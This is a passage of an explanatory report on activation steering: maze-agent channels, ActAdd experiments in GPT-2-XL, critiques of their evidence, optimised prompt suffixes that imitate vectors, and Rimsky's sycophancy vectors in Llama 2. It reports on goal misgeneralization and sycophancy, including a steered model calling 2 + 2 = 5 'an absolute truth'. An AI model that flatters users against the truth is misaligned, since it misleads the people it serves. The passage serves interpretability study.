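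The researcher then picked out mazes in which one of these channels was strongly active at the decision square. For channel 73, the outcome depended on where the cheese was:

| Position of the cheese | Mouse goes right, towards the cheese | Mouse goes right, towards the corner | Mouse goes elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training region | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| Outside it | 33% | 65% | 2% |

The later layers thus treat a high value as a signal to go right in both cases, but outside the training region the signal more often points to the corner. Some of the difference may arise because decision squares tend to be closer to the cheese when it is in the training region, which the researcher didn't control for.

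To test whether such channels affect where the mouse goes, the researcher set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where a signal to go up is rarely useful. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of these mazes, up from 40%, so this channel accounts for only part of the misgeneralization. The researcher also zeroed sixteen important channels in one of the original pair of mazes, and the mouse still went to the cheese.

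The study doesn't trace how the middle layer's information about the cheese's position turns into a signal to go up or right, or why that signal so often favours the corner. The researcher guesses that the network first learned to head for the corner and then gradually learned to find the cheese. Training would have ended once the mouse reached the cheese every time, before the older habit had disappeared.

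### An agent with several targets

In a more recent master's thesis, a student looked for similar channels in an agent that must pursue several things in turn. The student trained a smaller network, with five convolutional layers, on Heist, another Procgen game. The agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. In a test maze without locks, where it could have gone straight to any object, the trained agent still went for the blue key first 93% of the time.

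The student ran the agent along the same route four times, with a different object at the end each time, and compared the activations at each step. Some channels in the first layer responded to particular objects. In the later convolutional layers, the same channels responded to all four objects, and only their activation levels differed. A network that worked like the cheese agent might instead have had separate channels for the blue key and the gem. Each channel's average activation rose and fell similarly along the route for different objects, with mean correlations of 0.956 and 0.931 in two of these later layers.

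A channel might still have been mixing signals for different objects. The student checked this with sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations as a larger set of features and can often separate mixed signals. The features responded to several objects in the same way the original channels did.

The student then added the same constant to every activation in a late convolutional layer. With an offset of +4.8, the agent went for the green key first in 94% of runs, and with −5.8, it went for the red key first in 52%. This shift redirected the agent far more precisely than vectors made the same way as the cheese vector did.

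In maps of the activations, strongly negative values covered the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit, and they rose to near zero once it had collected the object there. The thesis calls this spatial gating. In a maze with four arms, the student set the activations in three of the arms to zero, and the agent went to the remaining arm every time. When the student shuffled the objects, the agent still avoided the zeroed arms. This experiment is stronger evidence than the ones with large offsets, because zero is within the normal range of these activations, while large offsets may push the network into states that it never reaches by itself.

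The thesis covers one game and one small network, and most of its results come from a single point in training. Still, it suggests that dedicated channels such as the cheese channels may occur only in agents with one kind of object to find. It also bears on the commenter's question about beliefs and goals, because the uniform offset changes which key the agent pursues without moving any of the keys. This looks more like changing a goal than moving a false piece of cheese does. But activations in this network normally rise as the agent collects keys, so a positive offset may just make the network respond as if the agent already had the blue key.

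## How is a steering vector made and added in GPT-2-XL, and when did it work?

Activation addition, or ActAdd, applies the maze procedure to text, using two prompts instead of two maze images. The researchers could subtract the maze images' activations number by number because the images were all the same size. Prompts can differ in length, so ActAdd also needs rules for lining up their tokens.

### The procedure

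To make GPT-2-XL continue "I hate you because" more lovingly, the group used the contrast pair "Love" and "Hate", layer 6 and a coefficient of 5. The steps are:

1. Split both prompts into tokens, with a start-of-text marker in front of each. "Love" is one token, but "Hate" becomes two, "H" and "ate".
2. Add spaces to the end of the shorter prompt until both have the same number of tokens. "Love" gets one space.
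3. Run the model on each prompt and record the residual stream at every position just before layer 6.
4. Subtract the recording for "Hate" from the recording for "Love", position by position. The result is the steering vector. Strictly speaking, it is a short row of vectors, one for each position, with 1,600 numbers in each.
5. Run the model on "I hate you because" as far as layer 6, multiply the steering vector by 5 and add it to the residual stream, starting at the front of the prompt.
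6. Let the remaining layers finish the calculation and choose the next token as usual.

At each position that the steering vector covers, the residual stream before the injection layer becomes:

new activation = old activation + c × (activation for prompt A − activation for prompt B)

Here c is the coefficient, prompt A is "Love" and prompt B is "Hate". The additions change the activations for "I" and "hate", while those for "you" and "because" enter layer 6 unchanged. Attention in the later layers then carries the effect to "you" and "because" and to the words the model writes next.

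The start-of-text marker, at position 0, also stays unchanged. Attention in GPT-2-XL only brings in information from earlier positions, and there are none before the marker, so its activations are the same for every prompt and subtract to zero. The same is true of any opening words that the two prompts share. "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and "The Eiffel Tower is in France" differ only in their last word, so their steering vector is zero everywhere except at its last position. When the group added it to "To see the eiffel tower, people flock to", that position fell on the comma, and changing the activations there was enough to make the model write that tourists go to the Vatican.

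The tokens in a contrast pair don't have to line up sensibly. One pair was "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". The words "do not" shift everything after them, so at the sixth position the procedure subtracts the activations for "weddings" from those for a padding space. The vector still made the model write about weddings. Padding also affects the vector, because a space after "Love" picks up information about "Love" through attention. The researchers chose spaces because they worked best in practice, while an end-of-text marker worked poorly.

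The user also has to choose the layer and the coefficient. Turner and colleagues usually searched layers 6 to 24 and coefficients from 3 to 20, and found that settings that worked for one vector often worked for similar vectors. The "Love" vector was most effective at layer 6, while vectors for more abstract subjects, such as conspiracy theories, worked better around layer 23.

### An example with one number per token

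The group illustrated the arithmetic by pretending that the residual stream has one number at each position instead of 1,600. In the example, they steer the prompt "I love dogs" with a vector made from the single prompt " wedding". The space before the word matters because GPT-2's vocabulary has a token for " wedding", while "Weddings" without a space splits into "W", "edd" and "ings".

Just before layer 6, the prompt " wedding" gives −10 at the start-of-text marker and +36 at the word itself. With a coefficient of 1, the addition looks like this:

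| | Start marker | "I" | "love" | "dogs" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I love dogs" before layer 6 | −10 | 20 | 35 | 5 |
| Added from " wedding" | −10 | +36 | none | none |
| Steered value | −20 | 56 | 35 | 5 |

With a coefficient of 2, the group would add −20 and +72 instead, giving −30 and 92 at the first two positions.

A commenter on the forum post asked why the −10 should be added, since the marker comes before the word and so contains no information about weddings. Adding it shouldn't affect the meaning much, and a contrast pair removes it. Suppose a prompt of one space gave −10 and +6. Subtracting these from the values for " wedding" would leave 0 and +30, and the steered values would be −10, 50, 35 and 5.

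### What the steered model wrote

These are eight of the group's demonstrations. The model wrote the text in the last two columns, and the table leaves out its profanity:

| Contrast pair (A − B) | Layer, coefficient | Prompt to continue | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Love" − "Hate" | 6, +5 | "I hate you because" | "you're a coward" | "you're a wonderful person" |
| "Intent to praise" − "Intent to hurt" | 6, +15 | "I want to kill you because you're such a" | A string of insults | "great actor" |
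| "Bush did 9/11 because" − spaces | 23, +1 | "Barack Obama was born in" | Hawaii, followed by an ordinary biography | "a secret CIA prison" |
| "Anger" − "Calm" | 20, +10 | "I think you're" | "right", followed by advice on teaching programming | The same insult several times, then an apology |
| "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" − "The Eiffel Tower is in France" | 24, +10 | The start of a sentence about where people go to see the tower | A square in Paris | The Vatican |
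| "Dragons live in Berkeley" − "People live in Berkeley" | 15, +4 | A message about moving to Berkeley | The writer came for the tech industry | The writer came for the weather and owns a large dragon collection |
| "I NEVER talk about people getting hurt" − "I talk about people getting hurt" | 15, +4 | A story in which a rock flies towards a child | The rock hits the child in the head | The rock "was never talked about" |
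| "I talk about weddings constantly" − "I do not talk about weddings constantly" | 20, +4 | "I went up to my friend and said" | "I'm sorry, I can't help you" | The speaker announces that he will talk about a wedding |

The first two are the clearest successes, because the steered model reverses the tone of a hostile sentence and still writes grammatical English. The Eiffel Tower vector is less precise. In the three steered completions the group showed, the tourists go to the Vatican, Florence and the French Quarter of New Orleans. All three completions avoid Paris, but none starts with Rome, and the last destination isn't in Italy. Slightly different wordings of the contrast pair worked much less well, and the group didn't know why.

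In several of the other examples, the steered model repeats the subject or even the wording of prompt A without doing what prompt A describes. The vector about people getting hurt should have made the story gentler, but the model wrote about people not talking about the rock, and a few sentences later the characters were "all still hurting". The wedding vector twice produced a speaker who says he is going to "talk about" weddings, a phrase from prompt A. This puzzled the researchers, who had recorded and added the vector at layer 20 and expected individual words to matter mostly in earlier layers. Turner and colleagues say that raising the frequency penalty, a setting that makes the program less likely to choose words it has already used, partly remedies such repetition.

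### How the group chose its examples

For each demonstration, the researchers generated three completions without steering and three with it, then showed the pair they found most compelling. The example that opens their forum post is an exception, chosen as the best of thirty. In it, the unsteered model continues "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen", and the steered model continues it with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The researchers explained that they wanted a striking change of sentiment without jarring profanity, and that three would have been enough if they had allowed profanity. Turner and colleagues reprint this pair at the start of their paper, but when they describe how they chose examples, they mention only choosing from three.

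Choosing the best of several makes a vector look more reliable than it is. If a completion shows the intended effect with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent completions shows it is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a vector works half the time, picking the best of three completions would give a good example 87.5% of the time. Picking the best of thirty would give one about 96% of the time, even if the vector works only one time in ten.

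Turner and colleagues had twelve vectors that they thought showed distinct abilities, but left one out because its first three completions were unusually unimpressive. The formula predicts ten or eleven good examples out of twelve if each vector worked only half the time, so keeping eleven doesn't show that they worked more often than that. The researchers had also selected the twelve by trying various contrast pairs until they found ones that worked, and did not report how many they had discarded.

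The group fixed the settings for generating text before the experiments began and took the first three completions from one random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. They later checked that the effects also appeared with two other seeds. In retrospect, one setting looked unusual to them. It restricted sampling to the most probable tokens that together account for 30% of the probability, which makes completions less varied than normal. They therefore asked an outside researcher, who didn't know their settings, to find the best ones for the unsteered model. The researcher recommended a limit of 50% and a lower temperature, which favours probable tokens. All the effects appeared again when the group repeated the demonstrations with these settings, and the group found them more impressive.

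The examples are good evidence that steering can produce these effects. GPT-2-XL would hardly ever write unprompted that Obama was born in a secret prison, so even one success in three is informative. The examples don't show how often an effect occurs or what proportion of contrast pairs work. The group did publish all three completions for each example in a notebook.

### Instructions and other failures

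The researchers hoped that a vector might eventually give the model any instruction they liked. To test this, they made a vector from prompt A, "Whenever I say the word goose I follow it with the special phrase AAAAHHHH", and prompt B, "I can say goose". They added it at layer 10 with a coefficient of 7 to a prompt about the geese in New York City's parks. The model didn't follow the rule. It produced disjointed text about dying, but one word looks like a scream ("heeee-oh"), so some of prompt A's content may have come through. The researchers concluded that they could make the model mention some of a steering vector's content whatever the prompt, but could not yet give it conditional instructions.

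Small changes to a contrast pair could also remove the effect. "Anger" minus "Calm" made GPT-2-XL abusive with a coefficient of 10 at layer 20, but " anger" minus "calm" had little effect at the same strength. The words are the same, but the different capitals and spacing make them different tokens for GPT-2-XL. The researchers checked whether the second vector was smaller, which could have explained the difference, but it wasn't. This failure counts against the idea that the subtraction isolates a general concept of anger, because both pairs express that concept equally. It also makes the method harder to use, since a person cannot tell by reading two prompts whether their difference will steer the model.

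Nor did a vector that worked in GPT-2-XL necessarily work in another model. Turner and colleagues tried five of the contrast pairs in Llama-1-13B, an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters. "Love" minus "Hate" and "Intent to praise" minus "Intent to hurt" again produced affectionate completions. The other three failed:

- With the anger vector, the model continued "I think you're" with "a very lucky person".
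- With the Eiffel Tower vector, the tourists still went to Paris.
- With the vector about people getting hurt, the rock still hit the child.

The researchers computed new vectors from Llama's activations, but they list the same layers and coefficients as for GPT-2-XL. Searching for new settings might have fixed some of the failures.

### Does the second prompt help?

The group advised against adding the activations for "Love" without subtracting those for a second prompt. In its experience, pairs worked better and did less damage to the model's other abilities, even when the second prompt was just a space. A plausible reason is that the activations for "Love" contain much that is unrelated to love, such as whatever the model computes for any short text, and subtracting the second prompt's activations cancels what the two have in common.

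The published examples are a poor test of this advice. The group added "Love" alone at layer 6 with a coefficient of 10 and got unloving completions, but its successful "Love" minus "Hate" vector had a coefficient of 5. The larger coefficient, rather than the missing "Hate", might have spoiled the result. The paper's example of the same failure differs even more from the successful vector. Turner and colleagues added "Love" at layer 10 with a coefficient of 3, and the model continued "I hate you because" with "you're a jerk" and further abuse. They describe this as the "Love" vector alone, but their table lists a blank second prompt. The table also lists a blank for the conspiracy vector, where it stands for spaces. If it stands for spaces here too, the example also counts against the claim that subtracting a space is enough to help.

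A commenter compared completions generated with 5 × "Love" and with 5 × ("Love" − "Hate"), rating them without knowing which was which. He found "Love" alone more loving 15 times and the pair more loving 12 times. Each was more coherent 13 times, and in several trials he saw no difference. The 15 to 12 split could easily be due to chance, so the test found no advantage for the pair. But the test was small, with one rater and one contrast pair, so it could have missed a moderate advantage.

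The commenter first thought he could explain why his result differed from the group's. He argued that the residual stream probably contains a constant component, and that adding "Love" alone would add to it. He had used TransformerLens, a software library that removes the average from everything the layers write to the stream, so he expected the problem to disappear there. One of the researchers replied that the group had used the same library, and that this adjustment doesn't change the model's output anyway. The commenter accepted this and withdrew his explanation. The researcher also acknowledged that the group's evidence for pairing came from early tests, probably with other prompts, and that he couldn't cite a particular experiment.

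In the only comparison at equal strength, the second prompt made no noticeable difference for "Love". Pairing may well help with some other vectors. Cancelling what two prompts share is a sensible precaution, and later methods also use differences.

### The search for a French vector

The researchers spent about an hour trying to make GPT-2-XL switch to French and failed. Their published attempt used the vector "Je m'appelle" minus "My name is", with a coefficient of 5 at layer 6. Given the prompt "I want to kill you because", the steered model continued in English with "I'm a boy", then wrote that "the 'appelle' is a mare" and "the 'appell' is a donkey". As with the goose vector, the output contained part of the steering prompt's wording without showing the intended behaviour. The researchers noted that they might have missed something simple.

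Two commenters addressed the problem. The first suggested a pair of prompts. In one, someone from Quebec explains, switching languages halfway, that they often slip into French by accident. The other would come from an American who speaks only English. The Quebec prompt was meant to describe the behaviour, give a reason for it and demonstrate it at the same time. The commenter asked others to test the idea but reported no result.

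The second commenter found what they called "an even dumber approach that works". They took three random sentences from Wikipedia, translated them into French and divided each sentence and its translation into matching phrases. They used these phrases to build mixed sentences that each began in English and switched to French at a different point. They added the activations for every mixed sentence with a coefficient of +1 and subtracted those for the corresponding English sentence. Their code produced 56 additions.

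The commenter tried this in GPT-2-small, the smallest model in the family, with a prompt about a former mayor of Detroit. The steered model switched to text that looks like French, though many of the words don't exist. To see how much of this was due to the model's own weakness in French, the commenter also gave the unsteered model a French translation of the prompt. Its continuation soon drifted into Spanish, so GPT-2-small evidently can't write much French, whether steered or prompted.

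One of the researchers then tried the 56 additions in GPT-2-XL at three layers:

| Injection layer | Result |
|---|---|
| 6 | Disrupted text with a few French words scattered through it |
| 16 | A noticeable tendency to mention French and sometimes write in it |
| 20 | A fairly quick switch to French |

The researcher was doubtful because the combined vector was so strong. The effect remained when every coefficient was reduced to about 0.8, but disappeared at 0.5. He estimated that even at 0.8, the additions should make up more than 90% of the residual stream at the positions they cover, largely overwriting the original prompt there. GPT-2-XL's French wasn't particularly coherent with or without steering. He called the approach very promising but concluded that nobody had yet shown a model switching fluently to French and continuing to make sense.

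The commenter's recipe produced an imperfect French vector, whereas the group's single pair had failed. The mixed sentences may have helped because they contain the change from English to French, or the many examples may have averaged out quirks of wording. Nobody compared the mixed sentences with the same number of purely French ones.

### Where in the prompt to add the vector

A steering vector is usually shorter than the prompt it is added to, so the researchers could have put it somewhere other than the front. They tested three places with the prompt "I went up to my friend and said" and the vector " wedding" minus a space, at layer 6 with a coefficient of 1. They generated 100 completions for each place and counted words such as "wedding", "bride", "married" and "honeymoon":

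| Position of the vector | Wedding words per completion | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Front | 0.70 | Coherent |
| Middle | 0.81 | Coherent |
| End | 0.87 | Often broken at the start |

The group concluded that the effect grows stronger towards the end, and Turner and colleagues repeat the claim in their paper. The data support it only weakly. The difference of 0.11 between front and middle would be slightly smaller than its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) even if wedding words occurred independently. A text that mentions a wedding once tends to mention it again, which makes the counts even noisier. The experiment also used only one prompt, and the group wanted to repeat it with others.

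Adding the vector at the end of the prompt produced broken text because the model continued the steering vector's word, "wedding", instead of the prompt's last word, "said". The model predicts the first new word from the residual stream at the last position of the prompt. With the vector added there at a coefficient of 4, the five most probable next words were "party", "ceremony", "dress", "with" and "photographer". None of them makes sense after "said", but as a commenter pointed out, they all make sense after "wedding". When the vector is added earlier in the prompt, it influences the last position only through attention, and the information from "said" remains in place. The researchers therefore added the vector at the front in their other experiments.

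Another commenter was surprised that the method worked when the tokens of the different prompts don't line up. They would have used many contrast pairs, averaged the differences at the position that predicts the next token, and added the result at every position of the new text. Contrastive activation addition later did something very similar.

### Two vectors at once

As in the maze network, the group tried adding two vectors in the same forward pass, "Love" minus "Hate" at layer 6 and " wedding" minus a space at layer 15, both with a coefficient of 5. The model then wrote more lovingly after "I hate you because" and more about weddings after "I went up to my friend and said". The researchers said combining vectors works "sometimes" and described their tests as brief. They published no counts, and the two results come from different prompts, each suited to one of the vectors. Individual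 completions that were reliably both loving and about weddings would have been stronger evidence that the effects combine.

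## Is adding a steering vector the same as adding words to the prompt, or adding noise?

The steered completions show that adding a vector can change what GPT-2-XL writes, but not how it does so. The vector might act as noise, in which case any disturbance of the same size could also produce strange text. Or it might act like an extra word in the prompt, in which case a user could type the word instead. Turner's group tested both possibilities in the forum post, mostly with the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector at layer 20.

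### Random vectors of the same size

If steering worked by disrupting the model, adding random numbers of the same overall size should have similar effects. The researchers drew numbers from a normal distribution and scaled them so that, at each position, their norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) matched that of the anger vector with a coefficient of 1. They added these numbers at layer 20 while the model processed "I think you're". The unsteered model continues this prompt with "right. I'm just not sure how to get there", and with the random vector it continued with "right. I'm just not sure how to make it work". The researchers saw no general difference between such completions and unsteered ones.

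The anger demonstration used a coefficient of 10, so the group also tried random vectors of that size. These changed the output. For example, the model began using female pronouns for Shrek, the male ogre of the animated films. But the text stayed about as coherent as before, and the group doesn't mention any increase in anger.

The group also ran dozens of prompts through the model with the anger vector, with a random vector and with neither, and compared the next-token probabilities. For most prompts, the anger vector changed the predictions less than the random vector did, as measured by KL divergence. A low divergence alone could mean that the anger vector does very little, but it also made the completions angry. This combination is hard to explain as disruption, which should change the text most when it changes the predictions most. The group concluded that GPT-2-XL tolerates noise fairly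 well but responds to particular directions in its activations.

By contrast, a vector made from random text caused the model to produce keyboard-mashing much like that text. To make the vector, the researchers subtracted the activations for spaces from those for "fdsajl; fs" and scaled the result to about the size of the anger vector. They then added it with a coefficient of 1,000.

### Large vectors and LayerNorm

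A small norm doesn't explain why " anger" minus "calm" fails. With a coefficient of 1, the group measured the effective "Anger" minus "Calm" vector at about 0.6 to 1.3 times the length of the residual stream for "I think you're", depending on the layer and position. The ineffective vector's relative length peaks near 1.4 in the early layers and falls to about 0.3 in the last ones.

One remaining difference is that the effective vector represents the word at two positions and the ineffective one at only one, because GPT-2-XL splits "Anger" into "Ang" and "er" but has a single token for " anger". The group did not test whether this difference matters.

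With a coefficient of 10, the anger vector is nearly ten times as long as the activations it joins, which makes it surprising that the model still writes sentences. LayerNorm's rescaling explains much of this, because the next step receives only

LayerNorm(h + c × v)

where h is the original activation, v the steering vector and c the coefficient. If h and v are equally long and don't cancel, v makes up roughly c/(c + 1) of the sum. That is 91% for a coefficient of 10, 99% for 100 and 99.95% for 2,000. Beyond a certain point, raising the coefficient therefore changes almost nothing.

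A commenter worked out that later layers barely alter a stream containing an enormous vector, because each layer computes its output from the rescaled stream and so the output has an ordinary size. At the steered positions, the model's prediction is practically fixed from layer 20 onwards. But attention also reads the rescaled stream, so later positions receive information of ordinary size, and the model chooses its next word at the last of these. Turner concluded that a huge coefficient can leave the text reasonable if later positions don't need the information the vector has overwritten.

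The group tried a coefficient of 2,000 with the anger vector. The prompt was about a dog that died and a refused raise, and ended with "I'm feeling". The model continued with "the stress of being denied a job because of it" and stayed mostly grammatical after that. The text didn't sound especially angry, so the example shows that fluent text is possible at this strength but doesn't show that the intended effect keeps growing.

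Adding the vector for "I talk about weddings constantly" minus "I do not talk about weddings constantly" made the model's output incoherent at a coefficient of only 100. It continued "I went up to my friend and said" with text that included "I don't know what i n the being of it". The group wrote that they didn't know why a larger coefficient worked and this smaller one didn't.

The answer may lie in how many tokens each vector overwrote. The anger vector covers two positions, so it replaced only "Yesterday" and a comma in an eighteen-token prompt. The wedding vector covers seven positions. Both of its sentences start with "I", so only the first position subtracts to zero, and the vector overwrote "went up to my friend and". That left the model with little more than "I" and "said".

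A commenter proposed a different reason. Someone who says "I do not talk about weddings constantly" probably talks about them a lot, so the two sentences suggest similar speakers. The difference between their activations may therefore not resemble anything the model normally computes, and at a coefficient of 100, the model receives almost nothing else at those positions. The two explanations are compatible, and the group could have distinguished between them by adding the wedding vector near the front of a much longer prompt.

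### Adding only part of the vector

Turner also wondered whether steering requires all 1,600 numbers of a steering vector. He proposed adding only the first part, such as the first 800 numbers, and leaving the rest of the residual stream unchanged. He thought there was a 75% chance this wouldn't work, because cutting off half of a vector should make it point in an extremely different direction.

The change in direction is smaller than he expected. If the entries are all about the same size, the cosine of the angle between the shortened vector and the full one is the square root of the fraction of entries kept. Keeping half of the entries therefore changes the direction by 45 degrees, and keeping 70% changes it by 33 degrees. By comparison, two random vectors with 1,600 entries are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart.

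The group added different fractions of the numbers in the vector " wedding" minus a space, at layer 6 with a coefficient of 4. They generated 100 completions for each of six prompts at each fraction and counted the wedding words. For five of the prompts, wedding words appeared only when the fraction reached at least 60%, and then became more common as it increased, with some noise. For the sixth prompt, "I went up to my friend and said", the count peaked at 70% of the vector, or 1,120 numbers, and was lower with the whole vector. The text was still coherent at 70%, as in one completion where the speaker announces "I'm gonna get married".

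The group offered an explanation they called highly speculative. Attention multiplies each entry of the stream by a weight and adds up the products. If the information about weddings is spread over all the entries, each entry the group includes should strengthen the signal a little. This would explain the general rise but not the peak. They thought the peak might mean that some entries carry more of the wedding information than others.

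A commenter suggested instead that the whole vector overshoots. It may push the activations past the range in which the model writes most about weddings, while 70% of it stays within that range. The commenter proposed varying the coefficient and the fraction together. If overshooting is the cause, a smaller coefficient should move the peak towards the full vector. This explanation seems simpler than the group's, since the model's text had already broken down with other vectors when the coefficient was too large. But only one prompt in six showed a clear peak, so the peak could also be due to chance.

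### Word embeddings and earlier layers

Tests with random vectors can't rule out the idea that the model treats a steering vector as an extra word. Some of the demonstrations support this idea, since the steered model sometimes repeated phrases from the steering prompt. The group first objected that text is more limited than vectors, because a prompt can't add three times " wedding" minus three times a space to the word "I". Still, a large enough vector might overwrite "I" in "I love you because", making the model continue as though the prompt were " wedding love you because".

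The anger vector at layer 20 contains the difference between the word embeddings of "Anger" and "Calm", plus everything that layers 0 to 19 have computed from the two words. If the model only needs the words themselves, the embeddings should be enough. The group tested this by adding 10 × [embedding of "Anger" − embedding of "Calm"] directly at layer 20. They then repeated the test with vectors that they recorded before layer 2, when the first two layers had already processed the words:

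| Vector added before layer 20 | Completions of "I think you're a" |
|---|---|
| Difference between the word embeddings | Not noticeably angrier than without steering |
| Difference recorded before layer 2 | Some insults, some compliments such as "very nice person" |
| The same, magnified about 2.9 times | More effective, but less so than the usual vector |
| Difference recorded before layer 20 (the usual vector) | Repeated insults |

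Residual streams have much smaller norms in the first layers than at layer 20, with a large jump between layers 0 and 2, so an unmagnified layer-2 vector might have had less effect simply because it was smaller. Multiplying the vector by 2.9 gave it about the same norm as the usual vector, but it still worked less well. The group concluded that the layers in between not only amplify the words but also add information that makes the completions angry. The post describes no such correction for the embeddings, so their failure is weaker evidence.

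When the prompt ended with "I think you're" instead of "I think you're a", neither the embeddings nor the layer-2 vector had much effect, while the usual vector worked with both endings. The group judged all these completions by reading them and published no counts.

The Eiffel Tower prompt had "eiffel tower" in lower case, but the steered model wrote "Eiffel Tower", which has different tokens. In an updated version of the post, the group cited this as evidence that the model wasn't just copying injected tokens. The evidence is weak, because the unsteered model also wrote "Eiffel Tower" after the same prompt.

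These tests are evidence against the idea that a steering vector is just an enlarged word embedding, but they don't show whether it acts like a word that the model has already processed. A word in an ordinary prompt also passes through layers 0 to 19, so it would be fairer to compare the vector with a real word in the text.

### Putting the word in the prompt

For this comparison, the group used sentences about the wedding industry and the shipping industry, which they had GPT-4 write. In one condition they added the vector " weddings" minus a space at layer 16, with a coefficient of 1. They put a space in front of each sentence so that the vector fell on the space and not on the first word. In the other condition they put the word " weddings" in front of the sentence and left the activations alone. The perplexity ratios were:

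| | Steering vector | Prepended word |
|---|---|---|
| Wedding sentences | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.994 | 1.132 |

At layer 16, adding the vector is not equivalent to adding the word. Their perplexity ratios are nearly the same for the wedding sentences, but the word raised perplexity on unrelated sentences by 13.2%, while the vector barely changed it. The layer probably matters, since adding the vector before layer 9 also raised perplexity on the shipping sentences, so a vector added early may act more like a prepended word.

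Adding a single word to the prompt is a weak comparison for steering. A sentence about container ships is an odd continuation of "weddings", so the model should assign it a lower probability. The group acknowledged that no competent person would prompt this way, and that a sensible prompt would be "In the following text, talk about weddings a lot". They wanted to find out whether the vector acts like an added token, not whether it is better than a good prompt. But they also summarised the result by calling steering "more effective and less disruptive" than the equivalent prompt, which could easily mislead readers. Comparisons with full instructions came later.

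Steering is identical to prompting when the prompt's embeddings are added, with a coefficient of 1, to a stream of zeros before the first layer, because that layer then receives the same input as it would from the prompt itself. The researchers therefore described activation addition as a generalisation of prompting, though they warned against reading most steering vectors as prompts.

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats an instruction in the prompt as a form of steering and fits simple models to the changes that the instruction makes in the activations. Popular steering methods did not reproduce these changes faithfully. Letting the strength of the vector vary from token to token brought steering closer to prompting and made it work better, but adding varying amounts of a single vector still couldn't capture more complex instructions. A fixed vector and a good prompt may therefore lead to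 similar text while working differently inside the model.

### Finding a prompt that imitates a vector

The group hoped that steering could bring out behaviour that no prompt can, and thought that probably no prompt would produce the same activations as their interventions. In their paper, Turner and colleagues imagine a model trained to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. The model may be capable of eloquent mathematical prose, but its training data contained none, so it correctly assigns such prose a low probability. Perhaps no prompt would elicit it, but steering might activate the model's eloquence and mathematical ability at once.

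Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, looked for text that has the same effect as a steering vector. One of the vectors makes a chat model answer English questions in German. Akar made it by averaging the differences in activations between German and English versions of questions with their answers. The search then worked as follows:

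1. Add the German vector at the formatting tokens between the user's question and the model's answer, and record the resulting activations at four layers. These are the target.
2. Put a suffix of twenty tokens, at first just a row of x's, after the question.
3. Try replacing single tokens in the suffix, using gradients to pick promising candidates, and keep the replacement that brings the activations closest to the target.
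4. Repeat this 250 times, then let the model answer the question with the suffix and without the vector.

The search minimises the squared distance between the two sets of activations:

loss = Σ ‖activations with the suffix − target activations‖²

The sum runs over the four layers and all the formatting tokens. Akar tested four small chat models on 30 questions each, with a separate suffix for every question, and used language-detection software to identify German answers. In a second version, the suffix started from a readable instruction:

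| Model | German answers, starting from x's | German answers, starting from "Please answer in German" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 96.7% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.7% | 93.3% |

On Gemma-2-2B, adding the vector itself at the formatting tokens gave 90% German answers, almost exactly the same rate as the suffixes. Starting the search from a readable instruction didn't help. The search changes tokens without checking whether they make sense together, so it may not preserve the instruction.

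Akar also turned the suffixes back into vectors. For each question, Akar subtracted Gemma's activations without the suffix from those with it, then averaged the differences. Adding this average with a coefficient of 2 made Gemma answer 80% of the questions in German. Converting a vector to text and back can therefore roughly preserve its effect.

A vector works for many questions, whereas each of these suffixes fits only one. But a single suffix that Akar optimised on 20 questions also produced German answers to between 73% and 97% of 30 new questions, depending on the model.

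The result weakens the claim that steering puts a model into states that text cannot reach. Text could produce the German vector's effect, even though the search didn't match the vector's activations exactly. The result doesn't refute the narrower claim that steering can produce behaviour no prompt can elicit, because a chat model will answer in German if asked. Akar tested only two kinds of behaviour and used few questions. Akar also designed the suffixes to imitate a vector, so their success depends on how well the vector works.

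The suffixes also don't make vectors redundant, because finding a suffix requires access to the model's internals and hundreds of search steps. Once it is found, anyone can use it in an ordinary chat window. To support the thought experiment about eloquent mathematics, researchers would need to find a behaviour that a vector produces but an equally thorough search for prompts does not. Turner's group did not run such a search for any of its GPT-2-XL vectors.

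## How did contrastive activation addition extend the method to Llama 2?

Most of the GPT-2-XL vectors came from a single pair of prompts, and small changes in wording could make them fail. In the summer of 2023, Nina Rimsky, who later published as Nina Panickssery, averaged over thousands of pairs instead. She was in a training programme for alignment researchers, mentored by Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic. She used Llama 2, which Meta released in sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters, to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear rather than what it represents as true.

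For *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering*, Rimsky drew 5,000 random examples from a dataset published by Anthropic. In each, an invented person describes their views and asks whether the model agrees with a claim. Rimsky made two copies of each example, one ending with the answer the person would like and the other with the opposite answer. She ran the 7-billion-parameter base model (the version without chat training) on both copies, subtracted the activations at the last token of layer 29 of 32, and averaged the 5,000 differences.

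Rimsky tried the vector on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Adding the vector made the model answer that fortune cookies come from China and that a penny dropped from the Empire State Building would kill someone it hit. Subtracting it made the model answer that nobody knows who invented the cookies and that the person would be fine. Rimsky concluded that flattering someone's opinions and repeating popular falsehoods partly share a cause inside the model. Oddly, the vector had less effect on questions written to elicit sycophancy. Even with the vector added, the model told a stockbroker who believed in free markets that the stock market needed some regulation.

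In August 2023 Rimsky steered the chat version of the same model in *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. The vector changed this model's answers too, and at one setting the model called 2 + 2 = 5 "an absolute truth". Subtracting the vector sometimes made the model contrary. For example, it denied that all positive numbers are positive, although the unsteered model also got this question wrong.

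Turner commented that Rimsky seemed to have reduced sycophancy beyond what Meta's training had achieved. Another commenter asked where she had shown this, because most of her results had no unsteered baseline. Rimsky then ran one and found that subtracting the vector changed the answers much less than adding it did. Her posts therefore gave clearer evidence that a vector could increase sycophancy in a chat model than that it could reduce it.

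### Averaging over answer letters

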